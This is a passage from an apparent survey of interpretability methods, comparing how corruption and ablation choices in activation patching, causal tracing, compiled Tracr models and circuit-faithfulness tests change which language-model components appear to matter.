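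The protein study tested two models, mainly ESM-3, on three kinds of sequence. ESM-3 filled the gap correctly 99.8% of the time in random sequences with two identical copies, 99.0% in natural proteins with identical copies, and 79.0% in natural proteins with approximate copies.

All the corruptions change the intact copy and leave the copy with the gap unchanged. Two of them use BLOSUM62, a standard table that scores how readily one amino acid replaces another in evolution. Pairs with similar chemical properties usually score high. In the example, the copy with the gap is RLRHQLSFYG_PFALG, and the missing letter is V.

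| Corruption | Other copy | Letter opposite the gap | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | KLRHQLSFYGVAFALG | V | Everything |
| BLOSUM: replace every letter with its most likely substitute | RIKYEIAYFAISYSIA | I | Chemical similarity |
| BLOSUM Opposite: replace half the letters with their least likely substitutes | KLRHQDWPDGRWPALI | R | Half the letters |
| Permutation: shuffle the letters | QLFHYGARFLKLSAVG | K | The set of letters |
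| Mask: hide every letter | All hidden | Hidden | The length |

Pomerants and colleagues first checked that these changes affect the repeat and don't just disturb the model. They applied each change to a control segment at the same distance on the other side of the gap, which harmed the model's predictions much less than changing the copy did. Replacing only 20% of the letters in the copy had a weaker effect. They compared circuits for the four corruptions in the table, which harmed predictions about equally.

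Their circuits consist of whole attention heads and MLP layers rather than edges. For each corruption, they estimated how much each component affects the log-probability of the correct amino acid and looked for the smallest set of top-ranked components that reached 85% faithfulness.

BLOSUM gave the smallest circuits overall. BLOSUM Opposite needed about as few components to reach 85% on random sequences and identical copies, but BLOSUM needed the fewest on approximate copies. Its circuits for approximate copies had about 17% of the model's components, on average 46 MLP layers and 158 of the 1,152 attention heads.

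The researchers then measured cross-recall, the share of one circuit's components that another circuit also contains. Most components of the BLOSUM circuits also appeared in the circuits from the other corruptions, especially for approximate copies. The researchers also measured cross-faithfulness by testing each circuit with ablation values taken from the other corruptions. Faithfulness remained comparable, and even the compact BLOSUM circuits did well under corruptions that had produced larger circuits. Pomerants and colleagues conclude that the choice of corruption affects how compact the circuit is more than which mechanism it reveals.

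### How well the protein result holds up

The recall result is weak evidence by itself, because a large circuit contains many of a smaller one's components by chance, and a random half of the model would contain about half of any circuit. Cross-faithfulness is a stronger test. If the BLOSUM circuit lacked something essential that masking disrupts, its faithfulness should fall when masking supplies the ablation values. Its faithfulness stays high, so most of the extra components in the larger circuits seem dispensable. However, the scores are relative to the circuit found with the corruption used in the test. A score of 1 means that a circuit performs as well as that one, which recovers only about 85% of the model's performance.

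BLOSUM circuits may also be small because patching misses some components. BLOSUM replaces V with I, which is chemically similar, so patching would miss a component that responds equally to both. Pomerants and colleagues prefer the explanation that BLOSUM ranks the relevant components better. Cross-faithfulness supports their explanation for attention heads, but it can't show which explanation is right for neurons inside the MLP layers. The circuits include most of these layers whole, so they usually contain a neuron that detects chemical similarity even if the search missed it.

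The researchers also searched for individual neurons with the permutation corruption on approximate copies. They recovered 83% of the neurons found with the BLOSUM corruption, but only 73.5% of those that respond to groups of similar amino acids or match other biological concepts. The biological part of the circuit appears to depend more on the corruption than the rest does. Some of the loss may be sampling noise. Across five random samples with the BLOSUM corruption, 9,461 neurons appeared in at least one circuit but only 3,394 in at least four. The percentages also leave out neurons found only with the permutation corruption, which would include any that the BLOSUM corruption hid. The conclusion is therefore well supported for heads and layers but less certain for neurons.

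### Why the corruption matters more for multiple-choice questions

All four protein corruptions remove the letter that the model has to copy. They differ in what else they remove, such as chemical similarity or the set of letters, but the model apparently needs little of that to fill the gap. The researchers also used the same metric throughout. For the multiple-choice task, one corruption changes the label of the right option, another also changes its position, and a third removes the question. Each tests a different step of the computation, so the circuits should differ even if the model always works the same way.

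The protein study therefore shows agreement only among corruptions that remove the repeated letter. If a researcher moved the intact copy further away instead, V would still be the answer, and the researcher would be using patching to look for components that track the distance between the copies.

*CircuitKIT* (2026) presents a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits. The toolkit uses corruptions that change the answer to find circuits, and corruptions that preserve it to test whether a circuit survives superficial changes, such as an added distracting sentence. Changing the labels of a multiple-choice question doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the correct token changes but the correct option doesn't. Mueller and colleagues count it as a change of answer, while Wu and Barez call it irrelevant to the meaning. Whether a corruption changes the answer isn't enough to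 predict the circuit, because the circuit also depends on the step at which the answer changes.

Pomerants and colleagues also have stronger evidence than Wu and Barez, because they measured the overlap between circuits, while Wu and Barez only reasoned about it. Cross-faithfulness scores for circuits found with changed labels and with replaced questions would test Wu and Barez's claim directly.

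### When a benchmark fixes the corrupted prompt

MIB fixes the corrupted prompts, so a method can't score higher just because its developers chose an easier contrast. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition with these fixed prompts, in which three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. One metric measures how far faithfulness is from 1, averaged over circuits of many sizes, so lower is better. On the colour questions with Qwen-2.5 0.5B, the best entry scored 0.04, the best earlier method 0.05 and random circuits 0.73. On the same task with Llama-3.1 8B, an entry that did very well elsewhere scored 0.45, against 0.09 for plain EAP.

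However, the fixed pairs also determine which edges raise a method's score. If only the labels differ, a circuit can omit all the edges that carry the scientific reasoning and score almost as well, while including them uses up part of its edge allowance. A high score on ARC with this contrast would be weak evidence about how the model answers science questions.

Methods that search with the same contrast as the test have a large advantage. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, EAP scored 0.03 with corrupted prompts and 0.29 with mean ablation, where lower is better. On the easier ARC questions in Gemma-2 2B, the scores were 0.04 and 0.22. Mueller and colleagues expected this result. They also trained a model to implement a known indirect-object circuit, which let them check the edges directly. In that model, EAP ranked true edges above false ones slightly better with mean ablation (0.78)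 than with corrupted prompts (0.73), where 0.5 is chance. This is a single model and a small difference, but it suggests that some of the advantage elsewhere comes from the match between search and test.

MIB's multiple-choice data include changes to both the labels and the order of the answer choices, so researchers could rank the methods separately on each kind of change and see whether the ranking stays the same.

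## Random noise and replaced words in the study of factual recall

Most of the corruptions described so far replace part of the prompt with other text. Researchers can also leave the text alone and add random numbers to the embeddings of the important words, so they don't have to find suitable replacement text. This method became well known through a study of where language models store facts. Zhang and Nanda later repeated the experiment with replaced words and got different results.

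### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching that restores clean activations in a run corrupted by noise. They studied GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, on 1,000 facts that it knew. One prompt was "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle". In the corrupted run, they changed the embedding $h_i$ of every token in the subject, here "The Space Needle", to

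$$h_i + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, (3\sigma)^2 I),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of token embeddings over a body of text. They then repeated the noisy run with some activations set back to their clean values and measured the probability of the right answer, using ten samples of noise for each prompt.

Noise lowered the average probability from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the residual stream at a single layer and position recovered the most at layer 15 on the last token of the subject, an average of 8.7 percentage points. A second group of influential activations lay in the last layers at the end of the prompt, as expected, since the model makes its prediction there.

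To find out which components were responsible, Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of MLP and attention layers separately. Restoring a single output did almost nothing, so they restored windows of ten consecutive layers. At the last subject token, windows of MLP layers recovered up to 6.6 points and windows of attention layers only 1.6. In another test, they restored the residual stream at an early layer but held the later MLP outputs at their corrupted values. This removed the effect of the restoration, while holding the attention outputs instead did not.

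Meng and colleagues concluded that middle MLP layers recall facts about a subject while the model processes the subject's last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any given fact. To test this, they developed ROME, which rewrites a fact by editing the weights of one MLP layer. On one benchmark, the edited model gave the new answer in 99.8% of cases.

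A successful edit is weaker evidence of where a model stores a fact than it might seem. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, cite earlier evidence that the best layers to edit often differ from those that localisation methods identify. They suggest that an edit can succeed by interrupting a necessary step of the computation, wherever the model stores the fact.

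### The same facts with replaced subjects

Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of prompts from the datasets of Meng and colleagues. The two prompts in each pair have the same number of tokens but different answers, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". Each prompt served once as the clean prompt and once as the corrupted one. Zhang and Nanda also corrupted the same prompts with noise at the usual three standard deviations.

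In GPT-2 XL, restoring five adjacent MLP layers at a time at the last subject token produced an effect with a clear peak near layer 16 when the subject was corrupted with noise. With replaced subjects, this peak did not stand out, whether the effect was measured by probability or logit difference. Noise also gave a more pronounced peak than replacement in GPT-2 large.

The original experiment combined noise with two other choices: probability as the metric and a window of layers. Zhang and Nanda also varied these two, so readers can distinguish the effects of all three choices.

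| Choice | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | Noise against replacement, for several window sizes | The peak is 2 to 5 times higher with noise |
| Metric | Probability against logit difference | The ratio of effects at the last subject token to effects at the middle subject tokens is 1.74 against 0.77 with noise, and 4.33 against 1.22 with replacement |
| Window | Restoring 3, 5 or 10 layers together against adding up their separate effects, with noise and probability | The peak is 1.40, 1.75 or 1.59 times higher when the layers are restored together |

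The metric mainly affects which token looks important. With noise as the corruption and the logit difference as the metric, the subject's middle tokens have a larger total effect than its last token, contrary to the hypothesis of Meng and colleagues. Replacing words instead of adding noise makes the last token stand out more from the middle tokens, but it flattens the peak over layers. The evidence for "middle layers" therefore depends on different choices from the evidence for "the last subject token".

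The window makes a weak peak look stronger. When Zhang and Nanda restored single MLP layers under noise, they found only a weak peak, at layer 15. They suggest two reasons why restoring several layers together has more effect than the separate restorations combined. The restored layers may block corrupted information that would otherwise pass through the window, or they may together carry out a step that none can complete alone. In either case, the effect belongs to the whole window, so a peak "at layer 16" doesn't mean that layer 16 holds the fact.

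Part of the gap between noise and replacement may come from the scale of the measurements. The clean logit difference averages 6.85 on these prompts. Because each pair runs in both directions, replacing the subject makes the average −6.85, so full recovery is a rise of 13.7. If noise brings the difference down to about zero, full recovery is a rise of only 6.85, and the same change in logits is twice as large a share of it. Measuring probability can produce a similar gap, because the same rise in a logit adds less probability when the right answer starts out very unlikely. But a change of scale would shrink the effects of all layers by the same factor, so it can't explain why the peak no longer stands out from its surroundings.

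### Evidence that noise disrupts the model

Language models are never trained on noisy embeddings. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal computation as well as hiding the fact, and they looked for signs of this disruption in the indirect-object task. They corrupted S2, the second mention of the subject, either by adding noise to its embedding or by replacing it with the other name.

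On clean prompts, the Name Movers, the heads that copy the answer to the output, place 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. With noise, this falls to 0.26, and the subject's first mention receives 0.21. With replacement, the heads attend as usual, except that the two names swap roles. Restoring the S-Inhibition heads recovers the whole logit difference after replacement (1.04), but only 0.49 of it after noise.

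The divided attention is ambiguous evidence. Noise on S2 hides the fact that one name occurs twice, and without this information, even a model that works normally should divide its attention between the two names. Replacing S2 with the other name changes which name is repeated instead of hiding the repetition. A better comparison would replace S2 with an unrelated third name, which removes the repetition but keeps the input ordinary.

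Restoring the clean outputs of the S-Inhibition heads does not return the Name Movers to their normal attention pattern. Zhang and Nanda speculate that other corrupted information reaches the Name Movers, but they describe their evidence as tentative.

Head 0.10 normally helps the model reach the right answer by signalling that a name has occurred before. With noise, it appeared to have a negative effect, and two of the three metrics detected it as harmful. The head is in the first layer, so it reads the noisy embedding directly, and its usual attention from S2 to S1 largely disappeared. None of the metrics detected it as harmful when words were replaced instead.

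Noise also gave unclear results on the greater-than task, in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" and should choose a number above 45. Zhang and Nanda either added noise to "45" or replaced it with "01". The table lists the heads they detected using the logit difference.

| Effect of the head | Found with both | Only with replacement | Only with noise |
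|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | 7.10, 9.1, 10.4 | 6.9, 8.11 | 0.9, 8.10 |
| Harms | None | None | 6.1, 8.6, 9.5 |

Four of the heads found with replacement (6.9, 7.10, 8.11 and 9.1) also appear in earlier circuits for this task, and Zhang and Nanda count this in favour of replacement. But the earlier studies also replaced the number with "01", so some agreement is to be expected. Heads 6.9 and 8.11 may matter specifically for the contrast between 45 and 01.

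Either kind of corruption can detect the strongest heads. In a four-layer model that completes Python documentation, both noise and word replacement detected heads 3.0 and 3.6 on all three metrics. Earlier work had found that these two heads move the answer to the end of the prompt. Noise combined with the logit difference also detected many other heads.

### The case for noise

Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement whenever possible, but they don't call the results from noise illusory or overly inflated. In one experiment, they gave GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, short arithmetic problems and restored one MLP layer at a time at the last token. For addition and subtraction, replacing the numbers gave an effect up to four times more concentrated than adding noise to them, the reverse of the pattern for facts. For multiplication, the two corruptions gave nearly the same result. So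 noise doesn't always exaggerate how localised a computation is, and no simple correction would convert one kind of result into the other.

The two methods can also agree on which heads matter. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted S1 and IO in the indirect-object task and measured the logit difference, noise and replacement detected the same five heads. With probability as the metric, noise on S2 detected a head that replacement had missed, Negative Name Mover 11.10, because it left the right name with a probability of 0.13 instead of 0.03.

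The replacement word or phrase must have a similar meaning to the original and the same number of tokens, but lead to a different answer. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) points out that suitable pairs may be difficult or impossible to find for some tasks, and that designing them is a matter of judgement. Zhang and Nanda accept noise as an alternative in such cases.

Replacing the subject also detects less than adding noise, because it misses whatever the two subjects share, as in the Merkel and Biden example. Zhang and Nanda pair Honus Wagner (baseball) with Don Shula (football), so replacement would miss any component that represents only that the subject is a sportsman. Noise can obscure this shared information as well as the sport, so restoring the component may help the model recover the right answer. If the middle MLP layers recall many properties of a subject, as Meng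 and colleagues propose, their measured effect should therefore be smaller with replacement than with noise.

This probably isn't the whole explanation for the lower peak. A component that raises the logits of all sports doesn't change the logit difference between baseball and football, so it should add to the noise peak only when the metric is probability. But Zhang and Nanda found that noise gave a clearer peak than replaced words on both metrics.

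### How much noise to add

The noise has to be strong enough to make the model fail. Meng and colleagues found that noise of one standard deviation had so little effect on the answer that they could hardly measure the effect of restoration. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the method is highly sensitive to the noise level, and that the model can still give the right answer when the noise is only slightly below three standard deviations.

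The noise level determines roughly how much of the original word remains in the embedding. If the coordinates of an embedding vary independently with standard deviation $\sigma$, the original word accounts for half of the variance after adding noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a tenth after adding noise with standard deviation $3\sigma$. GPT-2 XL's embeddings have 1,600 coordinates, so even a tenth could in principle be enough to identify the word. Noise therefore obscures the subject without deleting it, and how much the model can still use depends on how its early layers respond.

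Meng and colleagues also tried drawing the noise from a uniform distribution, matching it to the mean and covariance of real embeddings, and corrupting an extra token after the subject. The effects were generally smaller, but the early site at the last subject token remained. They concluded that causal tracing is robust to the form of the noise. Since every variant still used random noise, these checks couldn't reveal the difference Zhang and Nanda later found.

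A third way to hide the subject is to replace its embeddings with a constant vector, which carries no information about the subject because it is the same for every prompt. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* trains this vector so that restoring a component recovers as much of the right answer's probability as possible. In GPT-2 XL, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant, while no five-layer window recovered more than 20.2% with noise. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, the average was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise.

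The training favours high peaks, but it can't explain why values elsewhere are lower with the constant than with noise. So noise seems to spread small effects over layers that contribute little. The effects of some single layers also became visible with the constant, with attention layers 30, 32 and 34 each recovering more than 8% by themselves. These figures are for attention at the end of the prompt, so they don't settle whether the MLP peak at the subject is real.

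### Tests on newer models

Recent studies have traced facts in many models beyond GPT-2, often still with noise. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) ran causal tracing on 17 models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, using 100 facts and noise of three standard deviations. GPT-2 XL and LLaMA 3.2 1B showed the familiar effect in early MLP layers. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B and a DeepSeek model based on Qwen, early attention layers had the larger effect.

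A second test gave a different result for the two Qwen-based models. Recovery hardly fell when Choe and colleagues held the early attention outputs at their corrupted values. They concluded that this test doesn't suppress attention enough, and then set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero and counted how many plausible facts about the subject remained among the model's top 50 tokens. The results again suggested that early attention was important.

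Another possibility is that these models have a second path, so that attention is sufficient to restore the fact but not necessary for it. The early attention layers also receive the noisy embeddings almost directly, as head 0.10 does in GPT-2 small. Repeating the experiment with replaced subjects would help show whether the attention peak comes from Qwen or from the noise.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found a smaller role for attention in Qwen. The study traced four models, including LLaDA and Dream, which predict masked words from the text on both sides. In all four, the main early site was in the MLP layers at the last subject token. Qwen and Dream, which was initialised from Qwen, also had a secondary contribution from early attention. Gradient attribution and experiments that removed MLP layers supported the same location, so it is less likely that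 noise alone produced the result. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) used attribution patching and found early sites in both MLP and attention layers, across all tokens of the subject. This result agrees with Meng and colleagues about the early layers but gives less support to a special role for MLPs or the last subject token.

If noise damages the model, restoring a component might repair general damage instead of supplying a fact. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*. They studied models that send each token through a few of many small networks, called experts, instead of one large MLP. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, restoring the contribution of one expert in layer 44 raised the logit difference by 0.46 on average. Inserting the same expert's contribution from a different fact changed the difference by −0.03,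 so in this case the recovery was specific to the fact.

That result applies to the end of the prompt, not to the subject tokens. The expert accounted for only about half of its layer's effect. In a second model, Mixtral, the expert that Lu and colleagues selected helped less than other active experts in the same layer. Restoring a whole block can therefore succeed even if no single part of it is responsible.

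The choice of facts also affects which layers appear important. A model may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it recalls the fact or because the name sounds Swedish. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, separated these cases. They confirmed that middle MLP layers are important for prompts that require exact recall, but found that guesses and answers based on heuristics depended on late MLP layers at the last token. Averaging over a mixed set of prompts would combine the two patterns.

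Hochman and colleagues replaced the subject instead of adding noise, using 2,000 facts each for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They first looked for the layer after which the model needs no further processing of the subject, by copying the subject's activations from one layer into all later layers and checking whether the answer stayed the same. On average, the earliest layer at which it did was 4.6 of 32 in Llama and 8.0 of 36 in Qwen.

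Hochman and colleagues then looked for a set of layers that was sufficient for the answer and in which every layer was necessary. To test a set on "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they gave the layers outside it activations from the same sentence about Bill Gates. Such a set contained about six layers in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the embedding, and it often skipped layers. For over 80% of facts, the search also found a second, deeper set that was sufficient. They conclude that the common view of facts as stored in specific MLP layers is too simple. But their method treats each layer as a whole, so it can't separate MLPs from attention. They also don't know whether the model uses the second set in normal operation.

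Hochman and colleagues also checked whether the replaced subject affected the result. In a second version of the search, the skipped layers received the original subject's own activations from an earlier layer, so no information about Bill Gates entered the model. The number of layers needed hardly changed, but the second set now ended at layer 17.7 on average in Llama instead of 13.9, and at 20.9 instead of 18.1 in Qwen. They suspect that the conflicting information forces the model to compute the answer earlier to override it. A replaced word keeps the input ordinary, but it also adds evidence for a wrong answer, which can change the depth at which the model seems to retrieve a fact.

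## Compiled transformers whose correct circuit depends on the ablation value

When noise and replaced words give different accounts of factual recall, researchers can't check either account because nobody knows the correct circuit. A few very small transformers have a known circuit because their weights come from a program instead of training. Even in these models, two different circuits can be correct, depending on what replaces the ablated activations.

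### Programs turned into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. An operation applied to each token separately, such as checking whether it is an "x", becomes an MLP layer. An operation that selects some positions and averages a value over them becomes an attention head. The compiler graphs how the operations depend on each other, works out which values each variable can take, builds a block for each operation, assigns the blocks to layers and writes out the weight matrices. Each variable gets separate dimensions in the residual stream.

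One of the example programs computes, at every position, the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". For the input "y, x, z, x, w", the outputs are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5. The compiled model has two layers but uses only the first layer's MLP and the second layer's attention head. The MLP marks every "x" with 1 and every other token with 0, and the head averages these marks over the current and earlier positions.

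Lindner and colleagues proposed compiled models as a test for interpretability methods, since a researcher can compare a method's output with the program the model was compiled from. They acknowledge that these models are not necessarily realistic. Trained models often store more variables than they have dimensions, so the variables overlap, and trained models also use layer normalisation, which Tracr leaves out. A method that works on a compiled model may therefore fail on a trained one. A failure on a compiled model seems harder to excuse, but the circuit used as the correct answer can also be wrong.

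### An edge that carries only positions

Conmy and colleagues tested three search methods on two compiled models: the one above, called X-Proportion, and one that reverses a sequence. None of the methods fully recovered the circuits in the answer key. Miller and colleagues traced this to a mismatch between the key, which listed the edges that zero ablation requires, and the methods, which used resampling or approximated it. The table shows how their reasoning applies to X-Proportion.

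| Edge | What the model uses from it | Varies between inputs | Needed under zero ablation | Needed under resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to MLP | Which token it is | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MLP to attention head | Whether the token is "x" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Input to attention head | The token's position | No | Yes | No |
| Attention head to output | The proportion | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The head needs positional information to select the current and earlier tokens. That information is the same in every input, so resampling the edge from another input changes nothing. Setting the edge to zero removes the positional information, and the head can no longer select the right tokens.

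When the answer key matched resampling, all three methods recovered both models' circuits perfectly. Miller and colleagues had also changed two of the methods, subnetwork probing and head importance scoring, to score edges directly, which may explain part of their improvement. Both methods originally scored components, and Conmy and colleagues had included every edge between two important components, even if that edge did nothing. ACDC already tested edges, so this change can't explain its improvement.

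Conmy and colleagues had also reported that ACDC fully recovers the compiled circuits in their key when it uses zero ablation. So ACDC is correct both when it includes the positional edge with zero ablation and when it omits that edge with resampling.

Mean ablation can lead to either answer here, depending on how the mean is computed. A separate mean for each position keeps the positional information, while a single mean over all positions erases it because every position gets the same vector.

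### Measuring the indirect-object circuit again

The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small was not compiled from a known program, so researchers judge it by its faithfulness, which Wang and colleagues reported as 87%. They specified the circuit as edges at particular token positions but tested it by ablating whole heads, replacing each head's output with its mean over ABC sentences, which have three unrelated names. Miller and colleagues varied these choices and scored each variant by dividing the ablated model's logit difference by the full model's. A score of 0% means the ablated model has no preference between the two names, and a negative score means it prefers the wrong one.

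| Choice | Original test | Alternative | Effect of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to ablate | Heads | Edges | Much higher scores |
| Ablation value | Mean over ABC sentences | Activation from one ABC sentence | Lower scores, though for edges the difference was not significant |
| Token positions | Those the circuit specifies | All | Lower scores |

Some combinations gave scores below 0% and others above 100%. Ablating edges at the specified positions, which best matches the hypothesis of Wang and colleagues, gave a median well above 100%. A score above 100% is not better than 100%, because it means that the circuit prefers the right name more strongly than the whole model does and so leaves out something that normally weakens the preference. Miller and colleagues argue that such scores would have reduced the original researchers' confidence in the circuit and might have led them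 to include different edges.

Even when Miller and colleagues kept to head ablation with means at the specified positions, smaller details affected the circuit's score. The circuit scored higher on prompts that mention the subject first ("John and Mary … John") than on those that mention the indirect object first. The score rose steadily with the number of ABC sentences in the mean. This is consistent with the lower scores for resampling, which amounts to taking a mean over one sentence. A mean over few sentences still contains traces of particular names, which can interfere with the names in the prompt.

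The order of averaging also changes the result. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then computed one percentage. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives a much higher figure. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The averages are 2.05 and 2, so the original method gives 98%. The separate percentages are 75% and 1,000%, which average 538%. The second prompt dominates because the full model's logit difference on it is close to zero.

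Small denominators like this probably explain why a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. They don't explain all the variation, because the interquartile range, which ignores extreme values, was also large, stretching up to 50%. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

Miller and colleagues found similar sensitivity in two other published circuits. In the first, from a four-layer model that completes Python documentation, ablating edges with means gave much better scores than ablating them with resampling. The second is the circuit Pythia 2.8B uses to name an athlete's sport from three possibilities. When means replaced all activations, the model was right about a third of the time, the rate expected by chance. With resampling it was never right, because each corrupted prompt was about an athlete from a different sport, so resampling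 added evidence for a wrong answer as well as removing the evidence for the right one.

### Choosing the least harmful constant

Li and Janson call these two effects spoofing and deletion in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Suppose a classifier relies on one component to choose between two labels. If the component's information is missing, the classifier should give each label a probability of one half. If the classifier instead receives the component's activation from an input with the other label, it gives the wrong answer with full confidence. The loss is much larger in the second case, although the component is equally important in both.

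To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace a component's activation with the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(f_A(x, a),\, f(x)\big)\right].$$

Here $f(x)$ is the full model's output on a prompt $x$ from the task, $f_A(x, a)$ is its output with component $A$ held at a constant $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two outputs are (KL divergence in the circuit experiments). Gradient descent starts from the mean and improves $a$.

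No replacement that is independent of the prompt can have a lower expected loss than the best constant. A random replacement's expected loss is an average over the constants it might take, so it can't be lower than the loss for the best one. Any extra loss under zero or mean ablation must therefore come from spoofing, since the best constant carries equally little information about the prompt but gives a lower loss.

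The mean is the best constant to replace an activation with if the rest of the model is linear in that activation and the loss is squared error, but it can be a poor choice otherwise. Suppose an activation is −1 on half the prompts and 1 on the rest, and the model outputs the activation's square, which is always 1. Replacing the activation with its mean, 0, changes the output to 0 and makes the component look important. Replacing it with 1 leaves every output correct.

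On the indirect-object task, removing a single component usually did much less damage with optimal ablation. For the median component, the damage was 11.1% of that from zero ablation, 33.0% of that from mean ablation and 17.7% of that from resampling an unrelated prompt of the same task. Resampling from a matching ABC sentence came much closer, with a median ratio of 88.9%. The average damage from these last two methods, optimal ablation and ABC resampling, still differed widely (0.0035 against 0.0296), so they must give very different results for some components.

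The ablation value also affected the measured loss of whole circuits. With 1,000 edges, the best circuits under optimal ablation had 32% less loss than the best under matching ABC sentences, and 62% less than the best under mean ablation. Li and Janson also compared optimised circuits with the hand-made circuit of Wang and colleagues. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had 29% less loss than the hand-made one. Under the other methods, circuits with fewer edges than the hand-made one had 84–85% less loss. Li and Janson count the smaller gap in favour of optimal ablation, because the hand-made circuit rests on a detailed study of the model. They therefore assume that the hand-made circuit is nearly right, which is part of what a faithfulness test is meant to establish.

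Training the constants could create the behaviour instead of revealing it. Li and Janson tested this with random circuits of 400 to 500 edges. These circuits had a loss of 2.72 under optimal ablation, against 0.18 for an optimised circuit, so the constants can't produce the behaviour by themselves. They acknowledge that optimal ablation may still activate mechanisms the model doesn't normally use for the task, but they think a model is unlikely to have many of these for a complex task.

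Optimal ablation gives a reason for choosing one constant over another, but the best constant still depends on which prompts and loss the researcher chooses. Like a mean, it can preserve the information that a name comes next, so the circuit may leave out the components that establish this. A researcher who wants to include them needs different prompts or a different ablation.

The researcher also has to decide how many constants to train. For single components, Li and Janson trained a separate constant for most token positions. For circuits, they used one constant per component at all positions after the first, so that the method would work on prompts whose tokens don't line up. In X-Proportion, separate constants could reproduce the positional information, which would make the disputed edge unnecessary. The edge would probably be necessary with a single constant, which could not reproduce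 that information.

### Circuits that fail under another ablation

The choice matters even more for circuits that leave out most of the model. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) trains models so that a behaviour needs fewer edges. Each round removes the edges with the lowest EAP-IG scores, then trains an adapter, a small set of added weights, to reproduce the original model's outputs through the remaining edges. It keeps the cut only if task accuracy and performance on other text stay within set limits. Across four tasks and eight models, the resulting circuits were smaller than EAP-IG circuits from the unmodified model in 30 of 32 cases, by a factor of 8.1 on average.

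During both training and testing, the removed edges carry activations from a corrupted prompt. Senthil Kumar also used mean ablation to test some of the circuits for completing Python documentation. Accuracy was 0.00 for a 64-edge circuit in Gemma-3-1B and a 512-edge circuit in Llama-3.2-3B, but 0.92 for a 512-edge circuit in Llama-3.2-1B. Guessing among the four possible names would give 0.25, so the two failed circuits consistently scored a wrong name highest and had not simply lost the information they needed.

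The adapter's training may partly explain this sensitivity, since the removed edges always carried activations from corrupted prompts. But circuits from the unmodified models were similarly sensitive when they left out a comparable share of edges, and those that withstood other ablations generally kept most of the graph. This suggests that any very sparse circuit depends heavily on the values given to the edges it leaves out. Senthil Kumar therefore doesn't claim that the condensed circuits work when all other activity is set to zero.

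A comparison between circuits can change with the ablation value too. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits work better on the range of inputs they were found on than on other ranges. With resampling, they found a small advantage in every model. With zero ablation the advantage vanished, but in models with at least 410 million parameters the circuits' accuracy was 0.02 or less, too low to show much of an advantage. Mean ablation is a better test because the circuits kept an accuracy of 0.14 to 0.68 on their own range, and with it the advantage was not statistically significant in any model. They conclude that the advantage came from the resampled activations and not from real specialisation.

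Some findings depend much less on the ablation value. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) introduces a method for ranking heads that take over when others fail, and tests it on the Backup Name Movers in GPT-2 small. Rankings are scored on how well they separate backup heads from other heads, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The method scored between 0.941 and 0.974 whether the replacement was zero, a mean, a resampled activation or random noise with a matching mean and spread. Ranking heads by ablating them one at a time scored between 0.603 and 0.753. For this question, which heads were ablated together mattered more than the replacement value.

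### Can a task be separated from its ablation?

Miller and colleagues conclude that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology". They recommend zero ablation for researchers who want the indirect-object circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation for those who assume the model will output a name.

X-Proportion supports this claim only for the smallest correct circuit. Even someone who knows the whole program can't tell whether the positional edge belongs in that circuit without deciding whether finding the positions is part of the task. However, the model runs the same program under both ablations, and a researcher could describe all four edges and what each carries without choosing an ablation value. Miller and colleagues also suggest that a different test might have led Wang and colleagues to a different algorithm, but the compiled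 model gives no evidence for that.

The claim also doesn't apply to everything that changed the indirect-object scores. The number of sentences in a mean affects its precision, and the order of averaging affects how the results are summarised, but neither changes what the model has to do. According to Miller and colleagues, the choice between heads and edges has a right answer, since researchers should test a circuit made of edges by ablating edges. Better measurement could therefore remove some of the disagreement without redefining the task.

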